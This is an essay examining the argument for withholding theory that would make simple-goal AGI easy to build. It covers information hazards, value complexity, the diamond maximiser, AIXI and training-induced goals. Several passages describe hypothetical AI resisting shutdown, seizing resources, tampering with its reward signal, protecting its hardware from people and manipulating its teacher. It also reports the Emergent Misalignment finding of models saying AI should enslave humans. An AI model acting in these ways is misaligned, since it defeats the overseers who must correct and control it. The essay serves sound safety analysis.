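# Withholding Theory That Would Make Simple-Goal AGI Easy to Build

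## The argument and where it came from

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that can learn and plan across most domains at or above human level. People who worry about the risks of such a system have long disagreed about what a researcher who discovers how to build one should do. One answer is that the researcher should not publish an enabling theory, meaning one that would let a competent group build an AGI quickly and cheaply, until a safe design exists. A group with that theory could give its AGI a goal simple enough to state in one line, such as making as many paperclips as possible, well before anyone had worked out how to give a machine goals that are reliably good for people.

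Withholding here means deciding not to publish a result because of the harm it might do once it spreads. A company that guards a method to stay ahead of its competitors also keeps it secret, but for a different reason. The closest everyday parallel is in computer security, where researchers who find a flaw in a program customarily keep it private until a fix is available. Nonlinear, an incubator for projects concerned with humanity's long-term future, lists this custom in its survey of writing on dangerous information. The parallel is only partial, because someone who finds a software flaw can usually tell the vendor, who knows roughly how to fix it, whereas nobody yet knows how to make the fix that a researcher with a theory of AGI would be waiting for.

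Spelled out, the argument rests on five premises:

1. Given a working theory of AGI, builders could install a simple goal (one that they can state briefly and exactly, with no reference to what people value) long before they could install human values.
2. Such a theory may exist, and it would put AGI within reach of many groups.
3. Publication would bring the theory to someone who builds too early, and withholding it would delay that builder by a useful amount of time.
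4. Researchers can tell hazardous theory apart from the work that safety needs.
5. Secrecy costs less than it saves, and there is someone whom others can trust to decide.

A reader may grant the whole danger and still think secrecy a poor answer to it, perhaps because a rival would reach the same theory within months, or because the people working on safety would need to read it too. Supporters, for their part, do not need certainty about any premise. A formula in Nonlinear's survey helps to show why. It gives the value of a public statement about an extinction-level danger as

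V = ΔI − ΔIH

where ΔI is the gain in humanity's chance of survival because people are better prepared, and ΔIH is the added probability of catastrophe because the wrong people have learned something. Only the chance of extinction counts here, so the ordinary benefits of science drop out altogether. For an enabling theory, premises 2 and 3 bear on the size of ΔIH. Premise 4 bears on ΔI: if safety researchers cannot get anywhere without the theory, publishing it raises both terms at once, and the sign of V is anyone's guess.

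### The paperclip maximiser

The standard example of a simple goal is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AGI whose only aim is to maximise the number of paperclips. Its builders meant no harm, and the machine isn't hostile to anyone. It looks for the plan that leads to the most paperclips, and if that plan turns farmland, cities and eventually people into raw material, its goal gives it no reason to reject the plan. The goal is deliberately silly so that no one could mistake it for a human value, which lets the example separate a machine's capability from its goal.

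The example relies on what the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A planner can be thought of as two parts, one that predicts what each possible action would lead to and one that scores the predicted outcomes. Better prediction makes the planner more capable whatever the scoring part rewards, and replacing the scoring part leaves the predictions as good as before. A really intelligent machine might well notice that people find paperclips pointless, but that fact would inform its predictions without changing how it scores outcomes. This answers the common objection that such a machine would notice how pointless paperclips are. The thesis is about which combinations are possible and does not settle how often builders would end up with a bad one, or whether real systems divide so cleanly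 in two, and premise 1 depends on both.

The idea of instrumental convergence explains why a harmless-sounding goal could be dangerous. Machines with very different goals would benefit from many of the same intermediate steps, chiefly gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. A machine built to make paperclips can make more if it controls a thousand steel mills instead of one, and it makes none if someone switches it off. The reasoning is nearly the same for a machine that makes postage stamps. The incentive is strongest for goals without an upper limit, since a machine asked for ten paperclips has little use for a thousand mills. It also depends on whether the machine could win a struggle with its operators. If it expects to lose, cooperating with them serves its goal better.

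In an exchange on the economics site Econlib (2016), one writer asked another, Bryan, which step of the argument he doubted. The writer wanted to know whether Bryan thought a paperclip maximiser would not be hostile enough to be dangerous even if it were smarter than people, or thought so only of a machine of about human intelligence and did not expect such machines to go further. The first view would mean doubting instrumental convergence, while the second would mean doubting a separate claim, that an AGI would improve itself.

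Early versions of the argument relied heavily on self-improvement. Ben Goertzel, who had tried to build an AGI at a startup during the dot-com bubble, restated the argument in order to reject it in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010). In his version, an AGI without a provably safe architecture would probably go through a "hard takeoff", a very fast rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The resulting superhuman mind would probably be like most possible minds, which do not fit complex and fragile human values well enough to keep humans around. Goertzel agreed that the reasoning made sense for anyone who accepted the premises, but he did not accept them.

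How much one early builder matters depends on whether anyone gets a second attempt. *AGI Ruin*, a later list of reasons to expect disaster, includes the claim that failure on the first really dangerous try is fatal. If so, the theory has spread too far once one careless group has it, even if the other hundred groups that have it are careful. If people could instead contain an early failure and learn from it, premise 3 would lose most of its force, because an early builder with a paperclip goal would cause an accident that people could recover from.

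On this view, the difficulty of AGI has held such builders back so far. A contributor to *Advice for AI makers*, a thread on the discussion site LessWrong, described safe AGI as a problem for several geniuses over a decade or two. The contributor considered it fortunate that building any AGI at all was a similar, though lesser, problem, and said this was why "would-be meddling dabblers" had not already killed everyone. A theory that made AGI easy to build would remove that protection without making safe AGI any easier.

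One complication came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the group most associated with the worry. In Open Philanthropy's *10-27-2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a MIRI participant compared safe AGI with autopilot software, where engineers choose an architecture for the guarantees it gives about behaviour. He thought that the easiest and fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge" of machine learning and narrow algorithms. That supports premise 1, since a builder who took this route would skip the guarantees that safe AGI needs. But it is hard to reconcile with premise 2, because a kluge may have no compact theory behind it, which would leave a responsible discoverer with no single document to withhold.

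### Information hazards

Bostrom's 2011 paper *Information Hazards* supplied the general vocabulary. It defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Peer review and open criticism can correct harmful falsehoods, but they don't protect against a harmful recipe that works, and may even improve it.

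Three of his categories of hazard fit an enabling theory. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus or the blueprint of a bomb. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details for carrying it out. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something already available, so that people who would have overlooked it take it up. The working code of an AGI would be a data hazard, and the insight behind the code would be an idea hazard. Announcing that somebody has a theory too dangerous to publish could itself be an attention hazard.

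The line between ideas and details matters because a natural compromise is to publish the principle and withhold the engineering. One writer whom Nonlinear summarise doubts that this is always safe, because reaching a key insight can be harder than all the steps from there to using it, so most of the danger lies in the general idea. As an example of an attention hazard, Nonlinear cite the poisoning of Tylenol capsules, which had long been feasible before anyone did it and then happened repeatedly once the press reported it. The poisoners wanted to do harm, whereas the withholding argument is mostly about careless people, since hardly anyone wants an AGI that fills the world with paperclips. Careless people are harder to identify in advance because their intentions are good.

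Nonlinear also suggest that anyone holding such information ask roughly in order how large an effect it could have and, if the effect is large, how many others already know it or soon will. If many do, it makes sense to control what people do with the knowledge, as governments do when they outlaw building nuclear weapons even though the principles are public. If almost nobody does, controlling the knowledge itself may still work, as it did while only the United States knew how to build the bomb. An enabling theory has a large effect by definition, so the choice here depends almost entirely on how few people know it. A researcher can publish a withheld result later but cannot withdraw a published one, which favours waiting in cases of doubt.

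### The exchange of 2010

The people who first argued over this in public used an older vocabulary, much of it from Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* set out the design features he thought a benevolent machine would need. "Friendly AI" came to mean an AGI whose goals are reliably good for people, which writers now call "aligned AI". An AGI without such goals was "unfriendly", whatever its builders intended.

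In 2010 a member of LessWrong, where many readers followed the institute's work, posted *Preface to a Proposal for a New Mode of Inquiry*. The poster thought that AI had stalled and that its successes, such as a chess program that beat the top-ranked grandmaster and a robotic car that crossed 132 miles of desert, seemed to be isolated solutions to problems that had turned out easier than expected. The poster planned a series of posts that would rebuild the field as an empirical science of prediction. The preface promised a well-posed question and a strict procedure for comparing answers to it, but contained no algorithm. Early commenters complained about vagueness and grand language. Then someone asked whether the poster had thought much about friendliness.

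According to that commenter, Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute once said the institute's task was to "discover differential equations before anyone else has discovered algebra". Algebra stands for the knowledge needed to make a machine clever enough to be dangerous, and differential equations for the much greater knowledge needed to make one predictably follow the rules its builders give it. The commenter added that if the poster's ideas were right, publishing them would make more of the first kind of knowledge public.

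Another participant found the image absurd, because nobody can reach differential equations without learning algebra on the way, so the institute would have to discover both. In reply, the remark was corrected to say that the aim was to have differential equations before anyone *who isn't concerned with friendliness* had algebra. The original wording makes it sound as if the institute could skip the basic theory. The corrected version describes a race between two groups that both need that theory, with secrecy helping one group keep its lead. It also implies that safety work and dangerous work share a foundation, which is the difficulty with premise 4.

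The poster replied with some exasperation that people who thought the ideas were wrong considered their author a crackpot, while people who thought they might be right accused the author of helping to destroy humanity. The poster added that there was no hurry, because convincing the scientific mainstream would take a decade and progress after that would still be slow. This is an argument against premise 3, because withholding gains little if publication would not bring a dangerous builder much closer. One commenter countered that, as far as they knew, Yudkowsky belonged to a school of thought that held that nine geniuses in a basement could set off an intelligence explosion. A group like that would not wait for the mainstream. Another commenter reminded the poster that people tend to go through with what they have announced, and offered complete forgiveness for backing out.

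The longest dispute was about what the poster should do instead. The commenter who argued for withholding thought it was plain good sense not to publish, and asked whether anyone really believed that Yudkowsky and other responsible researchers had published all their insights. The commenter said that someone who wanted a career in AGI should join the Singularity Institute, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute or another group with a responsible approach, or else found one. Such a group, the commenter said, would probably share its insights only after a long probation and a commitment to stay for life. It would watch in particular for candidates who might put their scientific reputation ahead of the effect on the world.

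His opponent called this "security through obscurity", the computing term for protecting a system by hiding how it works. The group would be hoping that its secret work was on the right track and that no one else would make the same discovery. The opponent argued that building any AI, friendly or not, required understanding intelligence first, so the preliminary work had to happen somewhere. If it happened in the open, people who cared about safety could shape the discussion from the start. The opponent also thought the issue was too important for one institute and its admirers to appoint themselves stewards of humanity.

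The reply to the charge of obscurity was fair. People use the phrase to criticize reliance on a secret method when a publicly tested one was available, and no tested method existed for safe AGI. The commenter's own precedent was the export controls of the decades after the Second World War, when the United States required makers of advanced computers and machine tools to get permission before selling to the Soviet bloc. On stewardship, the commenter pointed to the institute's plan for what a friendly AI should do, which Yudkowsky (2004) had described in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. As the commenter understood it, the machine would give equal weight to the wishes of every living human being. That answers a worry about whose values the machine would serve, but not the opponent's point about errors, because a small group that shows its work to nobody may have the right goal and still be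 wrong about how to achieve it.

The opponent thought it an overreaction to treat a series of blog posts as dangerous, and recalled that the economist Robin Hanson put the chance of a hard takeoff below 1%. Another participant reported that when visitors and residents at the institute's house mentioned this figure to Hanson, he doubted he had ever given it. Someone else wrote that even 0.1% would be too high to want public discussion of how to build an AI, and linked to an essay in which Bostrom calculates that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. The calculation is valid on its utilitarian assumptions, but it compares a delay with a reduction in risk, and the participants disagreed about whether silence about a given theory reduces the risk at all.

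The commenter who advocated withholding eventually offered a more careful version of the position, which did not depend on a hard takeoff. It held that the discoverer should manage the spread of a result so that it reaches responsible researchers quickly relative to irresponsible ones. The commenter defined "result" very broadly, as any idea that had taken a long time to identify, even if it might come to nothing. No one in the thread had seen the poster's theory when the advice to suppress it began, and several suspected that there was nothing in it. The rule therefore applied to ideas because of their subject, before anyone knew whether they were sound, and would restrict a great many harmless ideas to contain a rare dangerous one.

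### The reply of 2013

In 2010 one participant guessed that the institute had no secrets because it had not got far enough to have anything worth hiding. Yudkowsky's post *Pascal's Muggle*, which LessWrong's topic page *Pascal's Mugging* dates to 8 May 2013, discussed how a machine should weigh tiny probabilities of enormous stakes. A reader sent MIRI five dollars to encourage more posts like it, and added that he gathered MIRI thought a lot of its research too dangerous to describe in public. His remark drew something close to an answer to the 2010 guess.

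The person who replied disputed "a lot" and said that, as far as they knew, no present-day knowledge was imminently dangerous. They favored not sharing because friendly AI projects needed to build a long-term advantage over other AGI projects, and could never do so if they published every line of research until it became dangerous. In the same discussion, a commenter who used "we" when discussing MIRI's hiring said that danger was almost never the reason for the lack of articles. Writing things up was hard, and the right person to pay for it was difficult to find.

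This argument for secrecy differs from the one about a single explosive theory. It does not require anyone to show that a particular paper is hazardous, because the harm would come from the lead that many individually harmless papers give away together. It therefore avoids the objection that no one can recognise a dangerous result in time. But the policy has to cover nearly everything, which increases the drawback described in premise 5, and to outsiders it looks just like a company protecting its position.

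Another commenter doubted that a group could keep such theory secret, writing that a group can hide a small, self-contained trade secret but not a large body of knowledge that many people must actively develop. The commenter also wondered about plausible deniability, which is a reasonable concern because a group that held dangerous knowledge would have a strong motive to deny it.

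## Is a simple goal easier to build in than human values?

A lead over other AGI projects is worth protecting only if those projects would build something dangerous once they had the theory. Premise 1, that builders could install a simple goal long before human values, is the reason to expect that they would. Most of the writing that supports this premise dates from when people pictured programmers typing a goal into a machine by hand. Companies now train their systems instead, which changes what "installing a goal" means.

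### How long a description human values need

Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a programmer who has to finish an AI without letting it consult people afterwards. According to the complexity of value thesis, such an AI will do acceptable things only if the programmer puts in a large amount of data about what is worth wanting. The amount is measured by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data.

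A goal such as counting some plain physical object is supposed to resemble a text that a short program can print, and human values a text that needs a long one. For example, a one-line program that prints "AB" 500 times reproduces a 1,000-letter text that alternates A and B. If the 1,000 letters were instead drawn at random, the text has no pattern, and a program that prints it has to contain more or less the whole text.

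A counting argument shows that almost all strings are patternless. There are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−k+1) programs that are at least k bits shorter, so fewer than one string in 2^(k−1) can have such a program. For strings of 1,000 bytes, fewer than one in 10^23 can have a program that is at least ten bytes (80 bits) shorter. Arbital gives the far more cautious figure of one in 1,024 and takes it as a reason to expect that attempts to reduce human values to one elegant principle will fail. That conclusion goes further than the arithmetic, which is about randomly chosen strings. Evolution and culture shaped human values, and either could have left a good deal of pattern in them.

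A list by the philosopher William Frankena is better evidence. It includes things that many cultures seem to value for their own sake, among them knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. To test whether some of these are only means to others, Arbital asks what a very powerful maximiser of happiness alone would do. A little more freedom often makes people a little happier, but the maximiser would have no use for free people if it could produce a vast number of brains set to maximum happiness, so freedom must be a separate item.

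In *Fake Utility Functions*, Yudkowsky took some of the blame for the search for a single formula. He recalled that he had once called the thing an AI steers towards its "supergoal", which sent some readers looking for one rule from which all ethics follows. Others doubt that anyone can rule out such a formula, because people might settle on something simple after enough thought. That is possible, but a builder can't program in a formula they don't yet know.

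### What happens when a piece is missing

A long description of human values is a bigger problem if getting most of it right doesn't bring most of the benefit, as Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) argues. The essay imagines minds that have nearly all of human value but lack one piece. A mind without boredom finds the best experience available and replays it until the end of time. Another mind values the feeling of having made a discovery or found a perfect lover but doesn't care whether either is real, so it lives in an illusion. Yudkowsky also imagines a machine that makes real discoveries with nobody conscious to enjoy them, though he says he isn't sure this is possible.

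The Alignment Forum's entry, also called *Complexity of value*, compares getting most of human values right to dialling nine of the ten digits in a friend's phone number correctly, which does not reach someone 90% similar to the friend. In Arbital's version, an AI given 950 correct bytes of a 1,000-byte specification may produce 0% of the value instead of 95%. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured anything of the kind.

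One critic observed that people do not all share the same values, so everyone is already a near miss to everyone else. This is a good reason to doubt that *every* small error is fatal, but Yudkowsky claims only that human values have more than one piece whose loss would be fatal. The differences between two people are also probably small compared with the absence of boredom or consciousness, and no person has ever been in a position to optimise the whole future. A mathematician among his readers objected to the boredom example, arguing that good search strategies include looking for new options, so a smarter machine would have a better form of boredom than people do. Yudkowsky had already answered this in his essay: efficient exploration stops being useful at some point, and the machine then spends the rest of its time on the best option it has found.

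Another reader accepted that relentless optimisation of a slightly wrong goal would make for a dull universe, but thought a machine could optimise that way only if it had an overwhelming advantage over everything else. Among competitors of similar strength, no single goal would be fully achieved. So the fragility argument depends a good deal on the assumption, from early arguments about self-improvement, that one machine would dominate.

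Yudkowsky's conference paper *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011) presented friendly AI as a solvable problem without a simple solution, and recommended that designers rely on detailed learning from human values. The complexity of those values is therefore an obstacle to writing out a goal in full, but how hard it would be for a machine to learn one remains an open question.

### The diamond maximiser

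The other half of premise 1 is that a short goal is easy to install. A standard problem in alignment research tests this: describe a program that, on a large enough computer, would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The problem uses diamond because the amount of it has a precise physical definition, the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. Counting these atoms requires no knowledge of ethics or human taste.

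The problem also gives the programmer unlimited computing power, so it doesn't matter how many plans there are to search or how long a calculation would take on a real computer. If complicated values and slow computers were the only difficulties in building a safe AGI, the diamond maximiser would be easy to build.

A simple goal, such as making as much diamond as possible, is not easier to build in than human values, partly because the machine is part of the world it is converting into diamond. It has to recognise that its own processor is a physical object, or it might take the processor apart for the carbon. It also has reason to build helpers and improve its own code, and each new version has to keep counting the same thing as diamond. A simplified version of the problem avoids these difficulties by assuming that nothing in the universe can affect the computer and that there are no other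 machines like it. The designers would still have to specify which part of the machine's model of the world is diamond.

*Ontology identification* works through this remaining difficulty by trying one design after another. It starts from AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that considers every computable explanation of its sensory data. Suppose AIXI's sensory data comes from a webcam. Each explanation is a program that predicts the next bits from the camera. The programmer knows what those bits mean, but everything else inside the program is in an unknown format. The program might contain an accurate model of every atom, but the programmer has no general rule for finding the carbon.

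The programmer could ask for pictures of diamonds instead, since the camera delivers pictures. The machine would then arrange to have pictures of diamonds held in front of the camera.

A more promising repair is to fix the format in advance. The programmer could require every explanation to be a simulated universe of atoms, with each carbon atom stored as an object of type 6, followed by a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The goal is then easy to write as a count of the type-6 objects whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 objects. But suppose the programmer knows about atoms and not about nuclear or quantum physics. When the machine sees the results of quantum experiments, no ordinary universe of simple atoms will explain them. The simplest remaining explanation is a universe containing a gigantic computer, made of simple atoms, that simulates quantum physics and sends the output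 to the webcam. The machine would try to maximise diamond in that imaginary outer universe, and it isn't obvious what it would do in ours.

A sensible agent would conclude that carbon had always been nuclei with six protons and keep pursuing its goal. When *Ontology identification* appeared, nobody had proposed even a candidate formula for this kind of reinterpretation. It also requires choices that the original definition didn't settle, such as whether carbon-14, which has two extra neutrons, still counts. The machine could ask its programmers, but it would also have to work out what "programmer" refers to in its new model of the world.

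The problem is more ordinary than the fictional physicist makes it seem. A real machine would use coarse models for some purposes and fine ones for others, rather than track every atom. It would revise these models whenever it found a more efficient way to represent things. Such revisions could disconnect a goal from diamonds long before the machine discovered any new physics.

This weakens the simplest version of premise 1, since a goal can fit on one line without anyone knowing how to build it into a machine. Human values still seem at least as hard to build in, because someone who cannot make a machine pursue diamond presumably cannot make it pursue justice either. But premise 1 also requires a period when people can build in simple goals and cannot yet build in human values. For chosen goals about the physical world, the diamond problem gives no reason to think there will be one.

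### Paperclips in particular

A participant in an old LessWrong thread, who had worked at the Singularity Institute for a year, went further and argued that paperclips are *harder* to specify than human values. A paperclip is a product of human culture with a shape, size, density and function, none of which is a basic feature of the universe that a new machine would recognise. But human values belong to creatures that a machine could find by looking for the process that built it.

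Someone objected that describing a shape to copy would take about a hundred bytes. "A hundred bytes in what language?" the participant asked. Others then suggested ways to define a paperclip. One was ten centimetres of steel wire, a millimetre thick, with three half-circle bends at stated distances from the end. Another was to sample a million paperclips, find the 10,000 most similar to each other, and count anything close enough to one of those as a paperclip. The participant answered by applying the second method to people, which would mean sampling a million, keeping the 10,000 most alike, and defining a person by resemblance to those.

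That parody shows the difference. Nobody minds that the paperclip recipe leaves out many real paperclips, but the same recipe for people leaves out real people, which would be a catastrophe. Even if an exact definition of "paperclip" would be very long, a crude one is enough because hardly anything depends on the borderline cases.

The main reply in the thread was that "paperclipper" stands for any machine that fills the universe with something worthless. The participant conceded that arbitrary machines of this sort would be easier to build than friendly ones, and continued to dispute the point only for paperclips specifically. That concession is enough for the withholding argument, because a careless builder who tries for paperclips and gets bent wire, or some object without a name, has built an equally dangerous machine, whereas a builder who tries for human values must get them right.

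### Goals about the world and goals about a number

The goals that are easy to install mostly concern something inside the machine. A reward signal is a number the machine already receives, so a programmer can tell it to maximise the total without solving the diamond problem. Proving a given theorem seems similarly easy to specify, and one participant in the thread offered it as a goal that everyone understands. Another pointed out that this is true only if the machine has unlimited time. A machine that has to stop early needs some way to rank unfinished answers, and it has to manage real hardware while it works.

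A machine that maximises a number is less clearly dangerous than one that maximises an object. In another discussion, one person expected the number-maximising machine to take shortcuts, first seizing the button that delivers the reward, then setting the right pin on its own processor, then writing the desired values straight into memory, until it had wrecked its own calculations. Since it could also set its clock forward, the person argued, ten billion years of reward would be worth no more to it than one second. Someone else replied that a more intelligent machine would do whatever it took to protect its hardware from people, because the pin stays set only as long as nobody switches the machine off.

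The two predictions assume different goals. A machine has a reason to take the shortcut if its goal depends on what its clock and memory show, but the second machine's goal depends on how long the signal actually lasts. That duration is a fact about the outside world, so specifying it brings back some of the diamond problem. The simplest goals to install may therefore be somewhat less dangerous than the paperclip example suggests, though I would not want anyone to rely on this.

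A later commenter on learning machines also thought that a paperclip maximiser was unlikely to arise by accident, because its goal is too elaborate. The commenter expected very simple goals, such as curiosity and a drive for control, to be dangerous and more likely to arise. Researchers already had rough computable versions of both.

### Goals that come from training

Developers train today's systems on examples and feedback, and whatever goals a system ends up pursuing result from that training rather than being written in by hand. Bill Hibbard proposed something similar in 2001. Simple machines would learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and engineers would then hard-wire the result as the values of more intelligent machines. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligence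 would recognise expressions better than people do and would not be fooled.

Yudkowsky replies in *Magical Categories* that examples never determine a concept by themselves. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images, and the number of ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles is 2 raised to *that* number. Any realistic set of labelled photographs fits an enormous number of these sortings, including some that count molecular smiley faces as smiles, because no such faces would have appeared in the training photographs. Which sorting the machine learns depends on how it generalises. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a story, which he says may not be true, about a neural network built to spot camouflaged tanks for the US Army. It correctly classified all the photographs the researchers had held back from training but failed the Pentagon's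 own tests, because the researchers' tank photographs came from cloudy days and the network had learned to recognise the weather.

Large language models have since turned out to generalise about human concepts much more like people do. This also changes description lengths, which always depend on the language used. Definitions of "paperclip" and "fair" in raw pixels would both be very long, but a program that can consult a trained language model needs only one word for each. The participant who thought paperclips were hard had made nearly the same point, arguing that a machine that understood human concepts well enough for "paperclip" could just as well be given the written description of Coherent Extrapolated Volition.

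Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* turned this into a challenge to MIRI. GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, seemed to follow instructions and stay within moral limits fairly well. Barnett concluded that specifying a function that closely reflects human values was easier than MIRI appeared to have thought. Such a function judges how good an outcome is from a description of it, and GPT-4 could do this about as well as an average person.

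Someone at MIRI replied that the old texts did not predict that a superintelligence would struggle to understand people. Barnett had explicitly said that he did not read them that way. His claim was about whether *people* could obtain a usable specification of human values. Nate Soares of MIRI tried to restate the argument with the example of a woman in labour who needs a lift to the hospital from someone whose car has a flat tyre. In his restatement, if a model learns what to do about her as a by-product of ordinary training, then human values are easier to extract from data than Soares was supposed to have believed, and so more like "diamond" than like random noise. Barnett said this came closest to his view. Soares said it would ease the part of alignment that involves choosing something worth optimising for, which he put at less than 20% of the problem.

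In MIRI's defence, one participant recalled predicting in late 2021 or early 2022 that language models would find ethical questions no harder than other questions. A reader replied that GPT-3 was already out by then, whereas Barnett was comparing 2023 with 2007. Another participant thought that Barnett used "human values" to mean the answers people give when asked, which GPT-4 can reproduce, while MIRI meant what people would want after a long and idealised process of reflection, for which nobody has an answer key. A third suggested that GPT-4's success should not surprise anyone who traces human values to evolution, because those values must then be simpler than the human genome, and GPT-4 is about 1,000 times larger than the genome.

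The older argument that understanding is not enough was largely about timing. Programmers have to give an early, limited machine its goal before it understands what they mean, and once it understands, it has no reason to replace that goal with the one they intended. Barnett's evidence weakens this argument, because GPT-4 had a good grasp of everyday morality while people could still study and retrain it. But the evidence does not settle what a system will act on, because a model that merely predicts which answers people approve of gives the same answers as one that acts on the reasons behind them. Barnett said he was uncertain about this part and that strong evidence was lacking.

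In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett granted that GPT-4 might predict human morality without caring about it, but he thought it more plausible that its good behaviour generalises in the natural way, as it would in a person. He added that this did not immediately make smarter systems easy to align.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained the language model GPT-4o further on 6,000 programming tasks in which the answers contained security flaws and did not mention them. The model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to a set of questions unrelated to programming, which the researchers had selected because they brought the effect out. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions. The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the training requests so that the user wanted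 insecure code for a computer security class. Answers to questions are weak evidence about lasting goals. Still, training on one narrow habit changed much more than that habit, and the change depended on what the examples implied about the intentions behind them.

A developer who trained a system to maximise paperclips might not get a machine with that single, simple goal, so trained systems offer little support for premise 1 if it means that builders can choose a simple goal and install it. The developer could still end up with a system that has a goal nobody chose, which would require neither a formula for paperclips nor a solution to the diamond problem. Premise 1 is therefore stronger as a claim that wrong goals are easier to get than right ones.

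However, someone trying to build a safe AGI may not need to give it all human values. One critic of MIRI compared its approach to making the fastest possible car safe when a speed limit would do, and said nobody wants a car that drives to wherever it guesses the passenger would like to go. A machine for limited tasks could leave the larger questions to people. In a discussion beneath Arbital's entry, the reply to a similar suggestion was that limited tasks have their own specification problem. A builder who wants all the cars painted pink still has to get the machine to stop when they are painted, rather than fill galaxies with pink cars, and to pause when somebody presses the pause button.

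## What theory would make AGI easy, and how many could use it

A wrong goal does little damage until someone gives it to a machine capable of pursuing it. Premise 2 is that some theory, perhaps still undiscovered, would let many groups build such a machine. Testing this premise means asking what the theory would have to contain, how it would change the cost of building an AGI, and how many groups could then afford to build one.

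### A complete theory that nobody can run

A general theory of intelligence with a slot for any reward has been in print for more than twenty years, and no harm seems to have come of it. The theory describes AIXI, the ideal agent that served as the starting point for the diamond problem. Its inventor, Marcus Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives a version that fits on one line. The agent lives through m cycles. In each cycle it takes an action a, then receives an observation o, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward r. In cycle k it chooses

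aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

where the round brackets after each max and Σ show what it ranges over, and q ranges over every program for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ.

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each program q is a possible explanation of the world. U is a universal computer that runs q on the agent's actions and prints the observations and rewards that would follow. The formula excludes programs that fail to reproduce what has already happened. Each remaining program gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight and simpler explanations count for more. The square brackets hold the total reward from now until the last cycle. The alternating max and Σ look ahead much as a chess program does, choosing the best action, averaging over the ways the world might respond, choosing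 the best action after that, and so on until the last cycle.

Suppose only two programs fit the history so far, one of 10 bits and one of 12. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/4,096, so the agent gives the shorter one a probability of 80% and the longer one 20%. One action earns 10 points if the shorter program is right and nothing if the longer one is. Another earns 6 points either way. The agent takes the first action, because its expected value is 8 points, which is more than 6. If it then receives nothing, the shorter program has predicted wrongly and is ruled out, and the agent relies on the longer one. This is the only way AIXI learns, and it needs no other. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, a fuller account of the model, describes a theory with no adjustable parameters, whose only assumption about the world is that a computer could in principle generate it.

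The formula doesn't specify what the rewards are for. In Hutter's example, the agent gets +1 for winning a game of chess and −1 for losing, but an engineer could instead connect the reward to a counter on a paperclip machine. Hutter listed several questions he thought somebody should investigate before letting a robot with an AIXI brain loose in society, including whether pure reward maximisers would be "egoists, psychopaths, and/or killers" or friendly. He also listed the possibility that such a machine would manipulate or threaten its teacher to get more reward.

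The theory was safe to publish because nobody can run it. AIXI would have to try every program to find the ones that fit its history, and some programs never finish. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) explains that AIXI is incomputable because there is no way to determine whether a given program will halt. Hutter's more exact term is "limit-computable", which means that a real computer could print a series of guesses at the best action and eventually settle on the right one, but nobody would know when it had.

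Hutter also defined a version that considers only programs up to a fixed length and stops each one after a fixed time. A computer could run that version in principle, but he describes it as still intractable. Even at a limit of 300 bits, which is less than 40 characters of text, there are about 4 × 10^90 possible programs, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Rougher approximations do work, on a very small scale. The most powerful one Hutter could report in 2012 learned tic-tac-toe, Pacman and a poker game by trial and error, without being told the rules. According to *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009), the poker game used a deck of three cards. In *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), the agent played tic-tac-toe against an opponent who moved at random, and its main difficulty was learning to avoid illegal moves, which lost the game immediately.

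Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, compare AIXI theory to thermodynamics, which does not immediately tell people how to build an engine. Hutter co-wrote the paper, and most of its authors work at Google DeepMind, so the criticism comes from insiders. They add that AIXI theory has arguably not been the main driver of modern AI. AIXI also cannot represent itself as part of the world, because it considers only computable programs and is not one itself. Some critics think its real problem is that it lacks a decision theory.

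But the same paper suggests that training a huge model to predict internet text can count as a limited approximation of AIXI's method of prediction. If so, the theory was harmless in 2005 partly because nobody then had the data or computers to approximate it well. How hazardous a theory is depends on what other resources its readers have, and those change after publication.

AIXI lacks a way to find good explanations and plans without checking every candidate, and an enabling theory would have to supply one. The disagreement over premise 2 is mostly about whether that missing part is short.

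### A compact core or a long list of parts

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects somebody to discover a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". He thinks today's large language models lack it and compensate with enormous amounts of computing and engineering. His main evidence is the human brain. Its design has to fit in the genome, which is rather small, and not much of it evolved after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with that same design invented farming, science and rockets. Researchers still don't know how the brain works after decades of effort and billions of dollars, so Byrnes concludes that at least one very powerful learning method remains undiscovered.

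He guesses that AGI at human level and human speed would need about one consumer gaming graphics card, even for training from scratch. If so, tens of thousands of actors around the world could train such a system. He also guesses that getting from the first impressive results to a system far beyond human ability would take between zero and 30 person-years of research. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario built on language models, puts the same step at millions of person-years.

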